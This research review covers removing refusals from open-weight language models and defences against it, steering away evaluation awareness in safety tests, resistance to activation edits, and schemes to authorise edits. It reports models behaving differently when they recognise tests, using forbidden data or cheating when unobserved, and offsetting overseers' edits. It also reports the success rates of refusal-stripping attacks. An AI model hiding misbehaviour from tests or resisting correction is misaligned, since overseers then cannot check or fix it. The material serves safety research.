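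The DDO figures of 1.8% and 65% come from different versions of the method. The first concentrates the decoy in one strong signal, and the second divides the neurons into eight groups that respond somewhat differently to each prompt. If a fixed total strength B is spread evenly over k signals, each has a strength of B/√k, so with B = 10, one signal has a strength of 10 and four have a strength of 5 each. In one test, using four groups instead of one raised the success rate of an attack on a single direction from 10% to 27%, but lowered that of an attack on sixteen directions from 5% to 2%. The defender has to guess which attack to prepare for, while the attacker can examine the published weights before choosing an attack.

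Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker does not fine-tune the model, because most people who remove a model's safeguards use ready-made tools that need no training. DDO is a reasonable defense against them. But fine-tuning also takes little effort. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the aligned model itself to write them. One person who does this can publish the resulting model for others to use without any training of their own.

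Hardening also works only if the attacker has no access to the unhardened checkpoint. A developer can ensure this by hardening a model before its first release. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms could apply DDO too, but this helps little with models that are already public, because attackers can start from the unhardened version.

### Defences against fine-tuning

Other researchers have focused on fine-tuning. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM is meant to train the model so that weight changes that would make it more harmful also make it worse at ordinary tasks.

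In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav showed that attackers may not need fine-tuning. They removed the refusal direction from the weights of protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, the share that the SEAM model answered rose from 2% to 73%. On another set, AdvBench, it rose from 0% to 96%. TAR did better on BeaverTails, where the rate rose from 5% to 26%. A model usually contains a lot of information that it is trained to withhold, so an attacker who only wants that information does not need to train the model further.

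To get these figures, Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently edited copies of each model and counted a request as answered if any copy answered it. The judge's mistakes can add up under this rule. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its mistakes were independent, 62% of requests that all 96 copies refused would still count as answered. Real mistakes are probably less independent, so the inflation should be smaller.

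The results for a single copy, chosen in advance on separate prompts, are more informative. On BeaverTails, the rate was 58% for SEAM, so its failure is real, but only 6% for TAR. On AdvBench, however, a single copy of the TAR model answered 30% of requests, up from 4% before the edit.

Kuo and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the removal of refusals during training. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, they compared it with the other defences:

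| Defence | Success of refusal removal (%) | Success of fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 77 |
| SEAM | 98 | 73 |
| TAR | 83 | 50 |
| ART | 65 | 77 |
| TAR and ART | 67 | 43 |

ART helped against refusal removal but not against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, although each attack still succeeded on a large share of requests. Developers can extend a defence to every attack they know about, but no combination has yet brought the success rates close to those of an unedited model.

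### Are newer models harder to strip?

Developers might be making refusals more robust anyway as they improve their safety training. The creator of one optimisation-based removal method has reported that older methods, which ablate one or more directions, increasingly fail on recent models. In November 2026 Young tested this on five pairs of open models, each with one model released 9 to 23 months after the other.

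Young applied both kinds of removal with the same search budget and then sent the edited models 972 harmful prompts. The table shows the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, from the older to the newer model. A positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based removal | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, about 30B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
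| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen, small | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Whether refusals became harder to remove depended on the model and the removal method. The newer Mistral model refused more than its predecessor before editing, but not afterwards. The newer OLMo model was much more resistant to direction-based removal but slightly less resistant to the optimisation-based method. An auditor who tried only one method could reach the wrong conclusion about either model.

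Many of the differences could be chance, because Young ran each method only once on each of the larger models. Repeated runs on the small models suggest the refusal rate after an edit typically varies by about nine points from run to run. Among the larger pairs, only OLMo's resistance to direction-based removal stood out under both statistical assumptions Young tried.

The results also depended on the choice of prompts. Gemma's small overall increase in refusals after direction-based removal came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. Refusals of these requests rose by 49 points, while refusals of requests from public benchmarks fell by 7.

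Young also tested eight published models from which other people had removed refusals, and four of them refused less than Young's best version of the same model. One version of the newer OLMo refused 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for Young's best, and its average score on capability tests was within a point of the original model's. The resistance that Young measured was therefore partly due to the limited search budget.

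The study gives developers no reason to expect that refusals will become robust simply because models improve. It also supports the broader pattern in the hardening results, in which resistance to one kind of edit is a poor predictor of resistance to another. But the study does not test deliberate hardening, since it does not establish how the developers trained refusal into each model. The models in a pair also differ in size and sometimes in architecture.

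### What hardening costs

Some methods reduce a model's performance much more than others. DDO lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the MMLU exam from 68.1% to 66.8%. It also lowered the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered from 94.8% to 91.6%. A repair step raised that share to 99.2%, but it also raised the automated tool's success rate from 18% to 22%.

In Kuo and colleagues' tests, TAR cut Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM cut it only to 63.0%. Few developers would publish a model that had lost 20 points on a general exam, and few users would choose it over an unprotected competitor.

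These defences can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests. After latent adversarial training, Llama 3 8B answered only 20.8% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, and after ReFAT it answered 60.4%. A model that refuses nearly everything will do well on a test that counts only harmful answers, so results for a defence mean little without a test on harmless requests as well.

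Computing time matters less. Muhamed and colleagues put the computing time for a DDO run at between 1/30 and 1/450 of that for a run of the retraining methods. The comparison is per run, and they tried 30 settings for each of their main models, which would take about an hour. That is still little computing time for anyone who can train a language model.

DDO also makes some unedited models refuse more reliably. Mistral 7B answered 41% of plainly harmful requests without DDO and 6% with it. But one kind of jailbreak, which rewords the request instead of attacking the refusal mechanism, still succeeded 37.5% of the time on the hardened Llama 3, down from 55.1%.

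A defence such as DDO is probably worthwhile for a developer about to publish a model's weights. It would stop many people who rely on the simplest tools, and would lower the model's score on a general exam by only about one point. But the main tests used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the leading open models are hundreds of times larger. Even with such a defence, a developer could not safely publish a model whose dangerous abilities are acceptable only as long as it keeps refusing harmful requests.

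### Removing the knowledge instead

Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection for open models will require eliminating harmful knowledge rather than relying on refusals. The most direct way to do this is to filter that knowledge out of the training data, because an attacker gains nothing by removing a refusal from a model that never learned the answer.

Tse and colleagues call filtering a model's training data one of the most durable defences available. They cite studies in which models trained from the start on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers patched afterwards. The filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

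Removing knowledge after training is much less reliable. Unlearning methods tend to hide knowledge instead of deleting it. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have undone leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Editing particular directions in the activations has also undone unlearning. Unlearning therefore has much the same weakness as refusal training.

Filtering has limits as well. A model can still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. Researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities, so developers can't be sure what to remove. An attacker with suitable data could also try to teach the model what the filter removed, although this takes more effort than removing a refusal.

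Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, is an example of data filtering in practice. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training texts and reinforcement learning environments. The company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the 57-point gain that the new model would otherwise have made over K3.

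Two features of this case probably limited the effect. First, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so filtering the new data could not remove what K3 had already learned. In the studies that Tse and colleagues praise, researchers filtered the data from the start. Second, hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering should work better for dangers that depend on specialised facts, such as how to produce a particular pathogen, because a developer can leave those out without making the model worse at most other things.

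Hardening refusals would not have been a real alternative for Kimi K3, because a defence that preserves refusals can't help with requests the model doesn't refuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when British and American government institutes tested the model, its safeguards did not block work on exploits or offensive cyber operations.

Filtering cannot prevent other kinds of misuse, because they rely on the same abilities as legitimate work. For example, a model that can write a polite business email can also write a convincing scam. Refusal is therefore the main protection against such misuse in an open model's weights, and hardening it is the only way to make that protection last longer.

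## The case for keeping models open to edits

Developers edit a model's internals to test and correct it, and a model that resists edits in general would weaken their edits as well as an attacker's. If nobody outside the company can write to the model's activations, there are also few attackers for the resistance to stop. By this argument, resistance does more harm than good in such a model. The argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, because anyone can edit them.

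Capping a model's activations when it drifts out of character is one way to correct it. But if models resisted edits, the harm would probably be greatest in testing, where developers have come to rely on edits for a problem that prompts alone may not solve.

### Testing a model that recognises tests

Many safety tests put a model into an invented situation and record what it does. In one Anthropic test, the model works for a company and learns from emails that a compliance scan could uncover its own misconduct. It also learns that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a log. A model that recognises this as a test may behave well for that reason alone, in which case its score is a poor guide to how it will behave in real use. The developer can try to suppress this recognition with an edit and run the test again.

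Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how researchers steered against 14 vectors that might carry evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrasting prompts, for example one stating that the assistant is being tested and one stating that it is talking with a user. The researchers applied the steering at every token in three sets of scenarios. The first set consisted of honeypots, which tempt a model to do something wrong.

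| Scenarios | Answers that mention testing, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering against ten random SAE latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so disturbing the model's activations does not by itself explain the increase. Even with the most effective vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots without steering.

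An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 did worse under suppression, sometimes taking misaligned actions on the honeypots at a higher rate than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably accounted for some, but not all, of the improvement during training. A developer who could only read the finished model's answers would have seen no misaligned actions on the honeypots.

Anthropic also ran longer audits, in which another model plays out a scenario over many turns. In one of them, the instructions marked a store of real user data as off limits. Sonnet 4.5 normally did not use the data. With the "fake or suspicious content" latent suppressed, it wrote that using the data would violate the policy and then used it. In most cases where its behavior changed, the model went along with harmful instructions or gave in to a leading scenario, rather than pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

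Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar experiment on an early version of that model. The experiment used three vectors, for recognising a test, for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently under observation. The control vectors came from sentence pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking changed little. The steered model still behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering.

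Evaluation awareness has since become more common. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it significantly more often than earlier models, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic's reviewers used interpretability tools to look for cases where evaluation awareness had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. However, cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Suppression tests could provide that estimate.

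The effect may no longer be modest. In an informal experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling the model that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice had picked the line because it seemed the most telling in earlier work.

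### A case with a known answer

Anthropic's results cannot establish that suppression reveals a model's ordinary behaviour, because nobody knows what Sonnet 4.5 would have done if the honeypots had been real. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026), Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda studied a model whose behaviour in deployment was known, because they had trained it to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), the model also learned to treat any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Steering the model towards deployment made it write fewer type hints in evaluations.

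Hua and colleagues computed their steering vector from the model before this training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reuse the method, which starts with 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in their framing. One prompt might open with "You are talking to a real user" and the other with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The vector is again the difference between the average activations for the two framings, taken at the last token.

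The timing matters because a developer may suspect that training has taught a model to behave well only in tests. If a vector from an older checkpoint still works, the developer can use it to examine the suspect model without having to extract one from that model. But type hints are harmless, and Hua and colleagues had trained in both the habit of using them and its trigger. A model that learned on its own to hide dangerous behaviour might respond differently.

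Donnelly and colleagues got weaker results with a vector built from the same prompts. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in words. They then compared steering with a line in the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the sign.

| Prompts | No intervention | Steered towards deployment | Told "not an evaluation" |
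|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 99.9 | 79.1 | 0.5 |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 14.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Steering removed most of the signs on ordinary conversations but few on the quiz-like questions of TruthfulQA, where the prompt itself makes it obvious that this is a test. The system prompt worked nearly everywhere, so developers might not need edits for this purpose, but its effect depended heavily on the wording. Telling the model that it was in deployment, instead of denying that this was an evaluation, lowered the BBH figure only to 61.0%. A more capable model might also treat an unprompted denial as another sign of a test, and the developer couldn't easily find out.

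### Vectors that disagree

All 14 of Anthropic's vectors made Sonnet 4.5 mention testing less often on the honeypots. Some left the rate of misaligned actions at 0%, while others raised it to as much as 8–9%. It is unclear which figure better predicts real behaviour.

Some vectors may mainly affect whether the model mentions a test, and others whether it recognises one. Donnelly and colleagues cite a case in which recognition rose while mentions fell. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Similarly, Heidari and colleagues found that in six open models, a probe for evaluation awareness separated test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well, but its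 readings had a correlation of less than 0.19 with how far the answers mentioned testing.

A vector may also represent something besides evaluation awareness. Suppose the first number of an activation tracks recognition of a test and the second tracks caution about doing harm. Steering against (0.8, 0.6) lowers both, so if the model then misbehaves more, either change could be the cause. Anthropic considers reduced caution a less likely explanation for Sonnet 4.5, because the contrasting prompts it used do not refer to good or bad behaviour and the SAE latents it used do not seem to represent ethics.

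But labels and prompts are weak evidence of what a vector does, as the harmful "brand identity" latent showed. In a case closer to this one, *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering the open model GPT-OSS-20B with sycophancy latents raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with scheming latents.

Suspicion is particularly hard to separate from evaluation awareness, because the details that make a scenario look contrived can also be signs of a scam. Anthropic raises this possibility for Opus 4.6 in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also protect the model in real use. Mowshowitz thinks this should not be very hard to check. In Mythos Preview, suppression mostly increased cooperation with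 misuse, which is compatible with both this reading and the more worrying one.

A vector that also removes caution makes a model look worse than it would be in deployment, while one that stops the model from talking about being tested, but not from recognizing it, makes the model look better. The true rate for Sonnet 4.5 could therefore be above 9%, and averaging over the 14 vectors would not determine it.

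A probe could in principle show whether an edit has removed the recognition, but current probes are not accurate enough. Donnelly and colleagues used ten probes to predict which answers would contain the section sign. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best probe had a median score of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. The direction that worked best for steering scored 0.49. Suppression tests can warn of a problem, as they did with the early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, but they do not yet measure how a model behaves when it detects no test.

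### What resistance would do to these tests

Resistance to edits would make the results even harder to interpret. When suppression leaves misbehaviour at zero, as it did for financial crimes, the developer hopes this means the model behaves well whether or not it recognises a test. If the model offsets edits, the zero could also mean that the edit had little effect. Many models already offset part of an edit, and general hardening would make them offset more.

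If a model is hardened against edits to its activations, the developer cannot simply compensate by making the edits stronger. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic set the edit strength to 0.1 times the average size of an activation in the middle layer, which was roughly the limit before garbled or otherwise odd answers became noticeable. If hardening made the model offset 60% of the edit, the effective strength would fall to 0.04, and restoring it to 0.1 would take a nominal strength of 0.25, two and a half times the limit. Hardening might also raise the limit if it protected the model's coherence, but a developer couldn't count on that.

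Some kinds of hardening could produce a misleading pass even without cancelling the edit. Latent adversarial training, for example, trains a model to behave well when its activations are disturbed, and a suppression vector disturbs them. The model might therefore behave well during the test but badly in deployment, where nothing disturbs its activations and it detects no sign of a test.

How much of this would happen in practice is uncertain, which is the weakest point in the case for openness. Current defences protect refusals against particular attacks and often fail against others. If they fail as often against edits to evaluation awareness, developers would lose little by using them. The published results for these defences concern refusal, so how much they would interfere with a developer's other edits is still unknown. The argument is stronger against any future method that makes a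 model resist every kind of edit.

### Corrigibility and mechanical resistance

Some people object on principle to a model resisting edits. A corrigible model accepts correction by its legitimate overseers, so it does not try to stop them from changing it, retraining it or shutting it down. It need not yield to a thief, who is not a legitimate overseer.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. At the time of the report, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

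Activation edits are a harder case than shutdown or rule-following, which concern a model's behavior, because a model can offset an edit without doing anything that resembles a decision. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found, for example, operate whether or not anyone edits the model. The model has not rejected a correction in any ordinary sense, so if corrigibility is a disposition toward overseers, counterweights do not violate it. But when an overseer's correction fails, knowing that the failure was mechanical does not help, so a developer who cares about control in practice has to treat this kind of resistance as a problem too.

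The cause of the resistance affects what the overseer should expect next. Counterweights respond predictably and their response levels off, so a stronger or better-placed edit can overcome them. A model that chose to resist could try something else when its first attempt failed, or hide what it was doing, and it would probably also be a risk during retraining and shutdown. The overseer could look for the difference by telling the model in one run that the edit comes from its developer, and in an otherwise identical run that it comes from an intruder. Chosen resistance would probably depend on what the model was told, while mechanical resistance should stay about the same.

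The mid-answer restarts of Llama 3.3 70B under steering are less clear-cut, even if the model was only reacting to its own off-topic text. If the steering had been an operator's correction, the model would have partly undone it to finish the task. Microsoft's draft puts accepting correction above finishing the task, so a model that followed it would do better to report the problem and stop.

When developers harden a model against edits, they can make it difficult for their colleagues to correct a flaw found later. The model's resistance to edits is not disobedience, since its overseers chose it.

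Openness to edits has a drawback, because a model that is open to all of its developer's edits is also open to edits that users would object to. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would limit its help with frontier model development in a narrow set of cases, using methods that included steering vectors. Users would not be told. Anthropic reversed this decision within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Public pressure stopped the edits only because Anthropic had disclosed the plan.

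### Theft and retraining

Anyone who steals an editable model can edit it, and the stolen copy keeps only the safeguards built into its weights. For a closed model, the risk of theft is the best reason to accept some resistance to edits.

Hardening a model against edits would probably not delay someone who stole its weights for long. Anyone able to steal a leading company's weights could probably also adapt an attack or fine-tune the model, and current defences work poorly against both. The thief would need more time and might end up with a somewhat worse model, but this benefit is modest compared with the loss of reliable tests.

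Serving a hardened copy and keeping an editable one for testing would create two problems. A thief might take the editable copy, and the developer would be testing a slightly different model from the one customers use. Decoy Direction Optimization changes only a few neurons, yet it made Mistral 7B refuse far more harmful requests even with no attack, so one copy cannot stand in for the other in a safety test. A developer who plans to publish the weights later should still harden them, then repeat the tests on the hardened version.

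Retraining is a stronger alternative to editing for correcting a model. It needs no extra software while the model runs, and it can fix problems that a single direction in the model's activations does not capture. Edits are faster and easier to reverse, but a company that could no longer use them could still correct its models by retraining.

Retraining is a poor substitute for editing activations when a developer wants to test an existing model, because it produces a new one. With a steering vector, the developer can run the same scenario on the same weights with the vector on and then off, and can attribute a difference in behaviour to the edit.

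Retraining can also hide what the developer is looking for. Donnelly and colleagues did this on purpose by training their model not to mention evaluations. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that remarked that the question was a test question fell from 43% to 20%, while the section sign showed that the model still recognised an evaluation in 99.9% of cases. A developer who penalised talk of testing for innocent reasons could end up with a similar model, but without a section sign to show that it still recognised evaluations.

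More realistic tests would reduce the need for suppression. Anthropic calls for such tests and also recommends auditing every frontier model's internals before release. Tests still need to become more realistic. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview in 7.6% of turns in its automated audits, but in only about 0.3% of turns in real coding sessions inside the company.

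## Resisting only unauthorised edits

A model that resisted an attacker's edits but not its developer's would seem to combine the benefits of hardening and openness. It would have to detect edits to its activations and determine whether the person who made them had permission. Researchers have trained models to detect some edits, but those models became easier to steer. Determining who made an edit is a more basic problem, because the activations don't contain that information.

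### Detecting an edit

*Steering Awareness* fine-tuned seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to report when someone had steered them and to name the concept. The training covered 500 concepts, but an eighth of the steering examples contained a random vector instead of a concept, and another eighth contained no edit. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the edits, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the seven reported steering on unedited runs.

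Weak edits escaped detection. Gemma 2 9B detected none at a strength of α = 0.5, 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. The paper explains this with a simplified statistical model, in which the ease of detecting a vector v depends on

signal = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ describes how much activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Adding 2 to the first number gives a signal of 2/1 = 2. Adding 2 to the second gives only 2/4 = 0.5, because changes of that size are common there anyway.

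The direction of the edit mattered as well. The researchers computed vectors in several ways, scaled them to the same average length, and compared them with the kind used in training:

| Source of the test vector | Similarity to the training kind | Detection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91 |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64 |
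| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9 |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0 |

The models had therefore learned to recognise a family of vectors rather than edits in general, so an attacker could escape detection by computing the vector differently. The models detected no random vectors partly because training had taught them to ignore these. But Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can also weaken refusals. The detection study tested only added vectors, whereas the standard way to remove refusals is ablation.

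Some models detect edits without such training. In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected edits about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and the production models raised no false alarms in 100 control runs. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that ordinary tests understate this ability. Ablating the refusal direction in Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, probably because refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts. False alarms also rose, from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained bias vector raised detection on new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

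Other results are less encouraging. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injecting a concept into Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. This shift fully explained the model's apparent detection of injected concepts.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by asking models which of ten tokens had received the vector. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose correctly 44–66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. However, the test used concepts that the models had already located well. On unedited runs, the models wrongly named a token 11–37% of the time on average.

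Detection may also depend on what the vector represents. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. A probe could still read the state where the model formed its answer, but the model did not report it more often than in matched control runs, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model could name the state without error.

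### Acting on detection

Detecting steering did not help the models in *Steering Awareness* resist it. The paper tested five of them on 150 factual questions while steering them towards a plausible wrong answer. The last two columns of the table show how often the steering produced that answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Detection after training (%) | Steering success before training (%) | Steering success after training (%) |
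|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3 | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.5 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

Every model became easier to steer, by 4 to 25 points. The size of the increase was not clearly related to how well a model detected edits. Qwen2.5 7B detected most edits and had the smallest increase, while Gemma detected slightly more and had the largest.

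Part of the increase arises because the test does not count incoherent answers as successes for the steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent, but a disproportionate share of their fluent answers were wrong.

Training also made Qwen2.5 32B less safe. Without steering, it complied with 23% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 1% before training. Under a vector that pushed towards compliance, it complied 32–36 percentage points more often than the untrained model, but most of that gap (22 points) was already present without steering.

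The first of the paper's two reasons for these results is that reporting an edit and producing an answer use different pathways. In Gemma, an injected vector turns towards a shared "detection direction" as it passes through the later layers. Its cosine similarity with that direction rises from about 0.2 at layer 28 to 0.75 at layer 41, and the model bases its report on the result. Nothing in this process subtracts the vector from the activations that determine the answer.

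The other reason is that the fine-tuning itself damages the model, partly overwriting what it uses to recall facts and refuse requests. The 23% compliance without steering supports this explanation. To separate the two causes, researchers could fine-tune a model on an unrelated task for the same length of time and measure how much easier it becomes to steer.

Gemma also lost much of its general ability, more than the Qwen models did. Its score on the MMLU exam fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the trained weight changes to 90% kept detection at 100% in one test and raised the scores to 58.0% and 33.2%. Scaling them to 50% raised the scores to 70.9% and 78.1%, but the model then detected only 43% of edits.

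As the paper suggests, training a model to answer correctly despite steering might work better. But this would be another form of general hardening, and the model would also resist its developer's edits unless it could distinguish them from other people's.

### The same edit from two people

Suppose a developer and a thief run the same model on the same prompt. At the same layer and token, each adds the vector v = (0, 1) with strength α = 2, which changes the activation from (3, 4) to (3, 6). Let G stand for all the later layers, c for the activations at earlier tokens and Θ for the weights. In both runs, the probabilities for the next token are

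G((3, 6), c; Θ)

This expression does not depend on who made the edit, so a model that resists a thief's edits must resist the developer's to the same degree, however well it detects edits. McKenzie and colleagues make the same point about models that restart mid-answer, which have "no way to distinguish" helpful from hostile steering.

The kind of edit does not establish whether the person making it has permission, though a model could still guess from it. A vector that suppresses refusals might seem more likely to come from an attacker, and one that suppresses evaluation awareness from a developer. But developers also remove refusals for research, and an attacker can copy a developer's vector. A line in the prompt saying that the edit comes from the developer does not help either, since an attacker can write the same line.

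Authorisation therefore has to come from a secret that the attacker lacks or from a check outside the model. A secret gives limited protection against someone who has the weights. Even if the model could verify a permission perfectly, the result would be another activation, which anyone with full write access could set to the value that means "authorised".

### Four ways to authorise edits

The table compares four possible designs by who could defeat them and how close anyone has come to building them.

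| Design | Holders who can defeat it | Built so far |
|---|---|---|
| Secret signal in the edit | Intruders who record it; anyone with the weights who finds or bypasses it | Locks on using a model, not on editing it |
| Signed edits checked by the serving software | Anyone who runs the model on their own software; intruders who can alter the check | A similar check for weight adapters |
| Separate editable and hardened copies | Anyone who obtains the editable copy; anyone who can break the hardening | Separate variants, but not this exact pairing |
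| Prompt that sets the level of resistance | Anyone who can write the relevant prompt | A prompt that raises resistance |

A provider can refuse an edit on its own servers without any help from the model. Once the weights are on someone else's machine, the hardened copy offers some protection, but it resists everyone's edits, including authorised ones. Conditional resistance is therefore least useful after the weights leave the provider's servers, which is when developers most need it.

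**A secret signal.** A developer could train a model to yield only when an edit includes a secret vector k, so that authorised steering becomes

h → h + αv + k

An intruder in the serving software could record k when the developer used it and add it to other edits. Someone who had stolen the weights or downloaded an open-weight model might never see k in use but could search for it. The weights must contain something that responds to k, and the attacker could use gradients to find which changes to an activation make the model stop resisting an edit.

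Nobody appears to have built a control that resists only unauthorised edits. The nearest example is *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025), which describes a lock on the use of two small models. Without the right key, a step in the serving software scrambles the final activation before it becomes word probabilities. Keys unlocked at least 91% of prompts in their own category, such as code or mathematics, and at most 10% in the others. The lock slowed text generation by about 40%. Khan assumes that the server's secret stays safe and that nobody can remove the scrambling step, but someone who runs the model on their own software can leave that step out.

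*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) uses a small set of the weights as the key. Changing these weights makes the model unusable, and restoring them brings back its full ability. This would protect a stolen file if the thief did not also get the key. But once someone unlocks the model, they have ordinary weights they can edit freely.

**Signed edits.** The developer could sign a file containing a steering vector, its layers and its strength, and the serving software would reject any edit without a valid signature. The model itself would not need to detect or resist edits. This would stop a customer with a steering interface, or an employee who can change a configuration file but has no signing key. Anyone who runs the weights on other software could still bypass the check. A signature shows only that someone approved the edit, and a developer could sign a vector for JSON output that looks harmless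 but weakens refusals.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a similar check for LoRA adapters. An adapter is a pair of small matrices, A and B, that changes the effect of a weight matrix W:

f(h) = Wh + λB(Ah)

Loading an adapter is an internal edit. The software first computes a hash of the adapter file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and compares it with the expected hash. It then loads exactly the bytes it has checked, without reopening the file, so nobody can swap the file between checking and loading. It also checks the adapter's dimensions and the scale λ. All this runs in a virtual machine that Intel's hardware isolates from the rest of the computer, and outsiders can verify which software the machine started with. The demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A steering vector is much smaller than an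 adapter, so it should be easy to check in the same way.

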